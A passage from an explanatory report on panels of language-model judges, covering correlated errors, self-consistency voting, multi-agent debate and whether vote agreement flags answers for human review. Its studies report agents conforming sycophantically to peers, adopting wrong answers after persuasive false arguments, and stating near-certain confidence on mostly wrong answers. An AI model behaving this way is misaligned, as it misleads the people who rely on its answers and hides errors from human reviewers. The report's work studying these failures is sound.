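To allow for this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. Within each group, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label for each right answer, then simulated judges who voted independently at those rates. This simulation produced the prediction of 94% for MNLI. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 94% and 72%, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

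A second test shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. This kept each judge's error rate but removed any link between the judges' errors other than item difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came close to the original value.

However, human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which items are hard for models. An item that people agree on may still be difficult for every model, and this method counts that difficulty as shared error. The main risk for someone relying on the panel is that the models tend to give the same wrong answer, because extra votes then increase confidence in that answer.

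### Repeated samples of one model

This problem is most severe when all the votes come from one model. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, with enough samples, a self-consistency vote always returns the model's most common answer, so its accuracy settles at the share of questions on which that answer is right. More samples make the vote more likely to return that answer, even when it is wrong.

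Ding measured how well this kind of agreement works as a confidence score. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants put questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and drew 50 samples each time, for 265,000 samples in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The table shows the science questions on which at least 80% of the samples agreed.

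| Model | Share of results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, agreed with itself most often but was no more accurate than the mini version. A system that automatically accepted its high-agreement answers would have been wrong almost half the time. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, so unlucky sampling or one badly written prompt doesn't explain these errors.

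Part of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across all the orders on only 35% of the questions. The answer key may also have been wrong for a few questions.

The 48% figure is not a fair estimate for current models, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and the main audit left out models trained to reason at length. A small check of three newer Claude models, using 48 science questions with ten samples each, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself most, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

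When questions have numerical answers, researchers can separate the error that all of a model's samples share from the random error in each one. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) did this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 2.5 million rough estimates of quantities from 15 open-weight models. Once they allowed for a model's average error on a question, its samples were independent, but that average error made up about 91% of the variance. Averaging 30 samples therefore reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging samples with no shared error would have reduced it by at least 74%.

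This helps explain why samples can be drawn independently and still be nearly worthless as extra votes. They all center on the same wrong number.

### Different models, the same wrong answer

Using models from several companies helps, but their answers are still far from independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. Repeated samples of one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6.

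Li and Hai's correlation is between the hidden scores behind the votes, so it isn't directly comparable with φ. In their simplest model, though, it limits how much a larger panel can reduce error. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an unlimited panel would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model.

Models also make overlapping errors on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues don't report what this figure would be by chance, and with only three wrong options, some matches are inevitable. The majority vote of all 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 84.3%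 of questions right compared with 90.5%.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses would include the right answer on 98.7% of questions.

Ding also found that models from different developers can share wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About five matches would be expected by chance.

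### Why a different developer may not be enough

A company that has one model check another needs to know how often both will accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split this rate into two parts. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then both accept the same false claim at a rate of

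*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36. Both models then accept 4% of false claims by chance and another 5.8% through correlation, or 9.8% in total. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the total to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces the total to 6.8%.

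Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they tested 15 open-weight models with classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared false acceptances were slightly more common across families. These results suggest that using a more accurate checker helps more than using one from a different developer.

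They also separated shared errors that a simple check can catch from those it can't. Each false claim, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", had a true opposite, "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have contradicted themselves, and anyone can see this without knowing the right answer. If both accept only the false claim, their answers look the same as correct agreement. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers, depending on the dataset.

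### Panels that beat every member

The main counterexample is *SynthAVE*, an Amazon study by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026). It used 21 judges, made up of seven models from different families with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported particular details, such as a color or material. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so by Kohli's formula they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

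Adding judges from different model families also helped more than adding copies of one model. Three judges from three families were right 91.8% of the time on average, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time. The correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model and 0.34 between those that didn't. Kohli found a much smaller difference between families, perhaps because that panel had few judges from the same family and no two that used the same model.

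The panel's accuracy in *SynthAVE* is probably somewhat inflated. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without review whenever the majority agreed with it, as it did for 89% of the products, so the reference answers partly depended on the panel. An expert checked 400 of these cases and overturned 12, none of which were among the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample. This is good evidence that unanimous verdicts are reliable on this task, although finding no errors in 100 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

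Even versions of the same model can form a useful panel if they work from different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three versions of a classifier built on the same model to identify speakers at council meetings. Individually, the versions were right between 84.7% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Between 24% and 30% of each version's errors were ones that neither of the others made, so the other two could outvote it.

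Fortuna and Bertalanič found a more limited benefit. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that used only one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. These results suggest that a panel is most likely to beat its best member when its members are about equally accurate and many of their errors are not shared. The effective number of votes can't predict this by itself, since it was about the same for the Amazon panel as for Kohli's.

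### When agreement remains useful

Agreement is more useful for ranking answers than for estimating the probability that one is right. In Kohli's study, 90.9% of unanimous MNLI verdicts were right, compared with 63.1% of the rest. At the 75% threshold, where a mistake costs as much as four reviews, the system should act on the unanimous verdicts and send the others to a person. At the 95% threshold, where a mistake costs as much as twenty reviews, even the unanimous verdicts need review, but a company that believed the 99.99% figure would act on them.

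Agreement can also save money, even if no one treats it as proof. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling a model once its answers had settled. The rule used 60% fewer samples than always taking 50, and it did not make more errors.

Some disagreement is normal in a good panel. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent 61% of the time. Too little disagreement can be a sign that the advisers are not independent. If Kohli's nine judges had been independent and all the items equally hard, all nine would have been right on about 3% of the items, but they were all right on 29%. Easy items can also produce this much agreement, so a company needs labeled cases to tell whether the cause is easy items or a lack of independence. Kohli's estimate of the effective number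 of votes became stable after 200 to 300 labeled cases.

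## What does discussion do to agents' answers?

A vote can only return an answer that the models have already given. If two of the insurer's three models misread a receipt and the third reads it correctly, the vote returns the misreading. Discussion could prevent this, because the two models would receive the third one's reading and might correct their own. Yilun Du and colleagues developed multi-agent debate in 2023 in the hope of such corrections, and it improved results on reasoning questions.

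### Debate compared with voting

A debate also gives the system several answers to vote on and several chances to revise, and either could raise accuracy without any exchange of arguments. According to a summary in *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), *Debate or Vote* (Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that majority voting accounted for most of the reported gains and that debate alone did not raise expected accuracy.

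*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of trying again. The experiment gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A single copy was right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of all five was right 76.2%. When the copies disagreed, they tried again, either alone or after reading one another's answers and reasoning. The majority was then right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Discussion used 57% more tokens than retrying alone. Tokens are the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

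Debate can look far more useful than it is when it is compared with a single answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, gave hard arithmetic problems to ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A single answer was right 25.6% of the time. The group was right 58.8% of the time after debating, and 61.0% of the time when its members instead revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

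Debate did help in one of the tests. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered 90% of difficult exam questions correctly after debating, compared with 86% in their first vote and 87% after revising alone. The test used only 100 questions, and the same model did slightly worse on arithmetic after debating.

### Answers that change before the reasoning

Batra and colleagues studied how peers' messages affect an agent, apart from giving it more time. They assembled 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. They tested three small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In each test, three copies of the same model answered separately and then debated for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, each copy revised its answer for three rounds but saw only its own earlier response.

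Batra and colleagues tested when an agent settles on a new answer. For each changed answer, they went back to the point where the agent had read the latest messages but had not yet written any reasoning. They made it answer immediately, then checked whether this matched the answer it gave after reasoning.

| Model | Match after reading peers | Match in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
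| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the cases where an agent changed its answer during debate, the new answer was already fixed before the agent wrote its explanation. A reviewer therefore shouldn't count the explanation as further evidence for the answer, even if it reads like the reasoning that led to it.

In a control experiment, Batra and colleagues inserted Qwen's reasoning about an unrelated question before the forced answer. The match was then 52.6% in debate and 48.0% in reflection. Most of the gap closed because the reflection figure rose. Part of the original gap may therefore come from having fresh reasoning to read, regardless of its author or topic.

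Peers' reasoning also had more influence than their answers. For Qwen, seeing only a peer's answer multiplied the odds of choosing it over the agent's own earlier answer by about 1.8, while seeing only the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. This could be reasonable, since an argument can contain evidence that a bare answer lacks. But when Batra and colleagues presented a peer's text, unchanged, as the agent's own earlier response, the agent gave it more weight.

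Agents in all three models also responded to how their peers were described, and a peer's stated track record (strong or poor) affected them more than its stated status (professor or ordinary member of the public). Track record is the better guide to accuracy, but the agents could not check whether the description was true.

### More agreement on wrong answers

Debate had little effect on how often the groups were right, but it made them more often unanimous when they were wrong. The table compares accuracy after three rounds with accuracy at the first vote, and unanimous errors after three rounds with those under reflection. The last two rows come from a twelve-round run and cover only questions the agents initially disagreed on.

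| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Change in unanimous errors | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Unanimous after twelve rounds of debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Unanimous after twelve rounds of reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

Llama's overall accuracy gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Debate raised its accuracy on safety questions from 73.9% to 78.1% but lowered it on knowledge questions from 75.7% to 71.6%.

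For an automated system, the rise in unanimous errors matters more than the small gain in accuracy. After three rounds of debate, Qwen's majority answer was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and on 9.8% all three copies gave the same wrong answer. About nine in ten of the group's mistakes were therefore unanimous, and a company that sent only split votes to a person for review would have missed them.

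Most of these agreements began as majorities. When the copies started two against one and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. When the original majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups both ended unanimous on its answer 76% of the time after debating, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection.

Batra and colleagues also calculated that after twelve rounds of debate, three agents were effectively worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes on questions where they initially disagreed, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. The loss is smaller across all questions because copies of one model have little independence to begin with. On this full set, the agents were worth 1.07 votes after three rounds of debate and 1.27 to 1.62 after three rounds of reflection.

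These results come from identical copies of small models using one form of debate, so the effects may not be the same size in other systems. But unanimous errors rose in all three models.

### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this kind of convergence with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Each agent chooses between two options, scored +1 and −1. The average score in round *t* is *m*(*t*), so 0 means an even split and 1 means that everyone has chosen the first option. In its simplest form, the model predicts the next round as

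*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[β(*J m*(*t*) + *h*)].

Here *J* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the preference each agent has without peer influence. β measures how consistently the agents act on these two forces, so it falls as their choices become more random. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and 1.

Suppose the group starts evenly split (*m* = 0) and the agents slightly prefer the first option (βh = 0.1). After one round, *m* is tanh(0.1), or about 0.10, so 55% choose the first option. If βJ = 2, *m* is then tanh(2 × 0.10 + 0.1), or about 0.29, after the second round. The table shows *m* over successive rounds for this group and one with weaker conformity, with the share choosing the first option in brackets.

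| Round | βJ = 2 | βJ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 (55%) | 0.10 (55%) |
| 2 | 0.29 (65%) | 0.15 (57%) |
| 3 | 0.59 (80%) | 0.17 (59%) |
| 4 | 0.86 (93%) | 0.18 (59%) |
| 5 | 0.95 (97%) | 0.19 (59%) |

While *m* is small, each round multiplies it by roughly βJ and then adds 0.1. If βJ is above 1, the group's preference keeps growing until almost everyone agrees. Below 1, *m* grows less each round and, in this example, settles near 0.2. The change at βJ = 1 is abrupt only in very large groups, and is gradual in the groups of three to ten agents typical of debates.

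The final level of agreement is a poor measure of how strong the original preference was. With βJ = 2, the group settles with 98.3% choosing the first option. Doubling the agents' own preference, to βh = 0.2, raises this only to 98.7%. The equation also doesn't depend on whether the first option is correct, so conformity spreads the agents' preference whether *h* reflects good evidence or a bias.

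Okawa tested the model on choices with no right answer, such as whether to give a task to Jane or John, and then on two more realistic decisions. In the first of these, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano proposed ways to invest $10,000 and revised them over seven rounds. At a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random, the copies came to share an initial preference for American assets within a round or two.

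In the other task, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged 148 pairs of responses, one from each model. The judges converged on favoring the model they were copies of. Low temperature also reduced investment returns in the first task and agreement with human judges in the second.

Conformity doesn't explain all of the agreement at low temperature. Less random sampling makes each agent repeat its own preference more reliably, so identical agents would agree more often even without talking. The equation reflects this because β multiplies *h* as well as *J*. The rise in bias after the first round is better evidence that agents influence each other.

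### Whether noise or variety prevents it

Several possible remedies follow from the model, including more random sampling, showing each agent fewer peers, and mixing agents that respond differently. Okawa found weaker consensus in groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 than in groups of three identical models. On the more realistic tasks, she mixed sampling temperatures instead of models. The bias score fell from 0.918 to 0.898 in the investment task (standard error about 0.010 for each score) and from 0.895 to 0.876 in the judging task (where one score had a standard error of 0.038). These reductions are small, and the bias remained large. Investment returns also rose slightly, but by less than their standard error and over only about five weeks.

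Bertalanič and Fortuna found less benefit from noise. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 made Qwen2.5-7B agents disagree more at first on the arithmetic problems. The average share giving the most common answer fell from 58% to 50%. After three rounds, that share was 84% at the lower temperature and 83% at the higher one, and accuracy was almost the same. This shows that early variety can disappear during discussion, but it doesn't rule out Okawa's remedy, since she tested temperatures up to 1.5.

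Mixing models also had uneven results. In three of four tests by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a team that combined two models was less accurate after debating than the better of the two single-model teams. In the fourth, a team of Llama and Ministral models solved 62% of the arithmetic problems, while the all-Llama and all-Ministral teams each solved at most 39%.

The largest deficit was in arithmetic, where a team of Qwen and Llama models solved 34% of the problems, compared with 59% for Qwen alone. This deficit is a poor guide to what discussion does, because the mixed team was already behind before its members exchanged any messages. At that point, at least one member was right on only 19% of the problems, compared with 40% for the Qwen team and 45% for the Llama team. Each mixed team also ran only once, on 100 problems per test.

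### How peer messages reduce accuracy

In their main experiment, Bertalanič and Fortuna ran ten copies of one model at a time for three rounds, with every agent reading the other nine agents' responses. They compared debate against reflection and against a condition in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. GSM-Hard consists of arithmetic problems, and MMLU-Hard consists of exam questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. The table shows the accuracy of the final vote.

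| Model and test | Reflection | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Debate was less accurate than reflection in every row, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

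The worst result, Ministral's on arithmetic, looks more like distraction than conformity. Agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' messages, but they didn't converge on another answer. On average, 42% of agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 55% after reflection. Unrelated reasoning lowered accuracy by 17 points, and relevant messages lowered it by a further 11. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from adding long passages to the prompt, whatever they are about.

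Conformity is a better explanation for Qwen and Llama. On arithmetic, 68% of Llama agents gave the most common answer after debate, compared with 47% after reflection, with no gain in accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna report "sycophancy" rates of up to 85.5% for these small models, but this measure appears to include agents that already held the most common answer, so it may overstate the share that gave in to their peers.

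They also describe a failure of voting, in which the majority discards a right answer that at least one agent has found. This does happen, but it also happens without discussion. On the exam questions, at least one Qwen agent was right 74% of the time after debate and 88% of the time after reflection, though some of the extra right answers after reflection were probably lucky guesses. The majority was right less often, by 14 points after debate and 21 points after reflection. The gap was smaller after debate because fewer right answers were left to discard.

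If about 60 of every 100 answers were right beforehand, discussion had hardly any benefit for Qwen on the exam questions. Its agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of right ones, so they would have gained about eight right answers and lost about eight. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite these percentages as evidence that voting also cancelled out a benefit of discussion, but the percentages apply to groups of different sizes.

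After debating arithmetic problems, Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98%, although only 14% of their answers were right. They were just as confident after reflection, when 37% of their answers were right. Across the six rows of the table, debate widened the gap between confidence and accuracy in three and narrowed it in the other three.

Debate made agents' stated confidence less useful for deciding which answers to check. Agents reported slightly higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but this gap was smaller after debate than after reflection in all six cases. For Qwen on the exam questions, the gap was 1.4 points after debate and 4.2 after reflection.

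### Conformity, correction and instability

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' answers might have changed it anyway. Hao and colleagues measured how often this happens on the 1,040 questions where their five GPT-4o copies disagreed. Each copy started from the same first answer in three separate conditions: it reconsidered alone, saw the other copies' answers, or saw their answers and reasoning.

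Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw peers' reasoning. Without the first condition, researchers could have attributed all of these changes to peers. Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it. By this definition, 29% of the agents that kept their answers when alone conformed.

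Even this definition may include some random changes, because an agent that kept its answer once might change it the next time. When Hao and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o the same difficult science questions, with no peers involved, pairs of its answers to the same question differed 22% of the time. Instability also varies greatly between models. When reconsidering without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

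Conformity can improve an answer. Of the 960 changes that met the definition of conformity, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Agents also showed some ability to tell good answers from bad. Adjusted for how many peers supported the agent's first answer, about 33% of agents that started wrong and had a correct peer adopted the right answer, while about 24% of agents that started right adopted a wrong one.

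False explanations could persuade agents, however. Hao and colleagues gave agents a wrong answer from one peer, either alone or with a plausible argument written for that question. Adding the argument raised the rate at which agents adopted the wrong answer from 64% to 87% for GPT-4o, from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. They chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are higher than an ordinary debate would produce. The arguments were also longer than the bare answers, which may have contributed to the increase.

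Text can sway a model even when it isn't attributed to a peer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer changed the model's answer 92% of the time when inserted without a speaker, compared with 51% when it came from one named speaker. Models that switched to a wrong answer gave it an average probability of 0.92, so a 90% confidence threshold would have accepted many of these errors.

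More capable models do not reliably resist conformity. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every leading model it tested, mostly towards answers close to the model's own. In the social scenarios of *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the least capable model conformed least, whereas in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, more capable models herded less. A model's confidence in its first answer may be a better guide than its capability, since *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that this confidence predicted conformity.

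For GPT-4o, discussion didn't change the overall accuracy of the group's decisions. Compared with reflection, full debate corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

Debate also did little to help when one agent was right and the rest were wrong, the case that originally motivated it. Hao and colleagues tested this by controlling how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. The agent was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peers, 14% with one, 61% with two, and 89% with three.

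## Can agreement still show which answers need review?

Discussion often turns split votes into unanimous ones, even on wrong answers, so a system that sends only split votes to a person can miss errors that the initial disagreement would have flagged. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on medical questions by recording every vote before and after the models consulted.

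### A consultation in five steps

The procedure adapts MedAgents, an earlier system in which language models play medical specialists. It uses nine calls to a model per question:

1. The model names three specialists relevant to the question.
2. Three agents, each playing one of the specialists, analyse the question separately and vote.
3. A coordinator summarises the three analyses in a report of three to five sentences.
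4. Each agent reads the report and the opening of its own analysis, then votes again.
5. A last call reads the three revised positions and gives the system's answer.

Each run used one model (Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B or Llama-3.1-8B) for every role. The models answered four-option questions, 1,272 from MedQA-USMLE (MedQA), which draws on the United States medical licensing exam, and 2,000 from VM14K, a Vietnamese set.

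Consultation hardly changed accuracy. In all six combinations of model and question set, the accuracy of the final answers was within 1.2 points of that of a simple majority of the first votes. But on MedQA, depending on the model, the share of questions with a unanimous vote rose from 56–90% to 84–97%. The share on which all three agents chose the same wrong answer rose from 5–11% to 8–24%.

### How well agreement picks out errors

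Nguyen and colleagues used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well agreement works as a warning signal. The AUROC is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 100 and a coin toss scores 50.

Agreement among the first votes scored 62–69 across the six combinations, while agreement among the final votes scored only 54–57. Both were scored on how well they identified errors in the same final answers, so the drop can't come from a change in which answers were right.

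The figures for Qwen3-32B on MedQA show how this happens. Of every 1,000 questions, the system answered about 833 correctly and 167 incorrectly. The table estimates how many answers in each group had a split vote.

| Votes | Split, among 833 right answers | Split, among 167 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before consultation | 103 (12%) | 85 (51%) |
| After consultation | 15 (2%) | 17 (10%) |

For a signal with only two levels, split or unanimous, the AUROC is 50 plus half the difference between the two percentages. That gives about 69 before consultation and 54 after, which matches the measured values. Flagging answers with split first votes would have caught half the errors, compared with only one in ten for split final votes.

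### Why the warning disappears

After consultation, the final vote alone isn't enough to identify which unanimous answers need review. On MedQA, unanimous final answers were right 81–94% of the time if the first votes had also been unanimous, but only 58–63% of the time if the first votes had split two to one. At the 75% threshold from the insurance example, a system should act on the answers that had been unanimous from the start and send the others to a person.

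The two groups became mixed because dissenting agents switched to the majority's answer almost as often when they were right as when they were wrong. An agent that disagreed with the other two adopted their answer in 59–72% of cases when its own was correct and in 63–78% when its own was wrong. A panel that started with two wrong agents and one right one therefore usually ended up looking as certain as one that had agreed from the start.

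The signal seems to have weakened because of which dissenters gave way, not just because nearly every vote became unanimous. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by keeping the recorded first votes and simulating new final votes for the questions that had split two to one, 200 times under each of several rules. When dissenters gave way equally often whether they were right or wrong, the AUROC was 54–57, about the same as in the real consultations. When only wrong dissenters gave way, the AUROC was 61–68, close to its value before consultation, although about as many votes ended unanimous.

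Disagreement can therefore still show which answers need review, even when agents converge. If dissenters gave way only when they were wrong, Qwen3-32B's votes would still be unanimous on 94% of the MedQA questions. But the system would be wrong on nearly all the questions where votes remained split, so reviewing those questions would catch about a third of its errors. The simulation identifies a cause but doesn't provide a remedy, because nobody can simply instruct agents to give way only when they are wrong.

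### What this costs at 80% coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers without passing them to a person. At 80% coverage, it keeps the 80% of answers it ranks as most reliable and sends the rest to a clinician. For Qwen3-32B on MedQA, 10.2% of the kept answers were wrong when the system ranked them by the first votes, compared with 15.5% when it used the final votes. With no review, 16.7% were wrong.

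If a clinician reviewed 200 of every 1,000 questions, ranking by the first votes would send about 85 errors for review, and ranking by the final votes about 43. Choosing the 200 at random would send 33. The final votes do little better than chance because they were unanimous on 97% of the questions, so the system has to choose among those at random.

### Whether other panels lose the signal too

Using three different models didn't prevent the loss. Nguyen and colleagues gave one role to each of their three models and repeated the test on VM14K. The mixed panel started with a better signal than three copies of Qwen3-32B, since its first votes were unanimous less often and its unanimous answers were right 86% of the time, compared with 80%. After consultation, its unanimous answers were right only 74% of the time, and the AUROC fell from 68 to 57. Much of the new agreement came from Llama-3.1-8B,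 the weakest member, moving towards the other two.

The AUROC still fell from 63 to 55 when Qwen3-32B agents read one another's full analyses, so the short report doesn't explain the drop either. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar loss in a panel of seven judges. They were unanimous on 25% of cases when they voted blindly, but nearly all disagreement disappeared after one round of seeing one another's verdicts and short explanations. Most of the convergence came from seeing the verdicts and having a second try. The explanations added only 4.3 points.

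The medical study tested only open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, using a single round of consultation and multiple-choice exam questions. No clinician reviewed the questions or used the system. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), clinicians reviewed reports that an ensemble of three models had written about medical records. They agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts they reviewed but with only 18 of 24 two-to-one majorities. This supports treating disagreement between the models as a warning, although the clinicians had read the models' reports before giving their own verdicts.

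In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of error in a panel that included a commercial model, but also a way to catch many of these errors after discussion. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debated questions in eight subjects. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models first disagreed, 24% ended with all three giving the same wrong answer. Each model also gave a probability for every option. The system averaged these probabilities and applied a cutoff set using questions with known answers. If more than one option remained plausible, it sent the question to a person.

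This rule flagged 82% of the unanimous answers that were wrong and 32% of those that were right. About 4% of the unanimous answers it didn't flag were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers. Probabilities can therefore show uncertainty even when the votes are unanimous. A plain 95% threshold on the average probability did almost as well, flagging 79% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones.

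However, results varied widely by subject. In law, the rule flagged nearly all the wrong answers but also 96% of the right ones, so it automated very little. In mathematics, it caught only 11% of the unanimous errors.

### Testing the remedies

Nguyen and colleagues' simplest remedy is to keep the first votes and use them to decide which answers need review. The consultation already produces these votes, so this requires no extra computation. A system can also consult only when the first votes are split. Or it can draw five independent samples from one model and consult only if fewer than four agree. The table compares these options for Qwen3-32B on MedQA.

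| Approach | Calls per question | Accuracy | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always consult, use final votes | 9 | 83.3% | 54 |
| Always consult, use first votes | 9 | 83.3% | 69 |
| Stop early if first votes agree | 4.9 | 83.3% | 70 |
| Five samples, consult if fewer than four agree | about 6 | 85.6% | 80 |
| Five samples, never consult | 5 | 86.3% | 78 |

Stopping early is better than consulting every time. Across all six combinations, it needed 4.5 to 7.0 calls instead of nine, and its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure's.

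The case for consulting only when the samples disagree is weaker. This was more accurate than always consulting, by 1.2 to 4.2 points on MedQA. But it beat taking the majority of the five samples without consulting in only one of the six combinations of model and dataset, Llama-3.1-8B on VM14K, by 2 points.

The five samples also gave a better warning signal than the three first votes, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Nguyen and colleagues generated the five samples with more randomness, and each AUROC in the table is based on that approach's own answers.

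Two other experiments help explain why selective consultation avoids harm without adding much. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) used debate to classify how parts of an argument relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and made 236 worse. Debate improved many more predictions than it worsened when the system's first prediction was uncertain, but when that prediction was confident, 62% of the changes were for the worse. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate helped about equally often at every level of initial disagreement. High disagreement identified cases where debate was unlikely to make a right answer wrong, but it didn't help predict where debate would correct a wrong one.

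### When the first votes are unanimous and wrong

Keeping the first votes can't reveal an error that every agent makes from the start. For Qwen3-32B, 10% of the unanimous first votes were wrong on MedQA and 20% were wrong on VM14K. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) found the same problem with eight samples of the smaller Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on 746 MedQA questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

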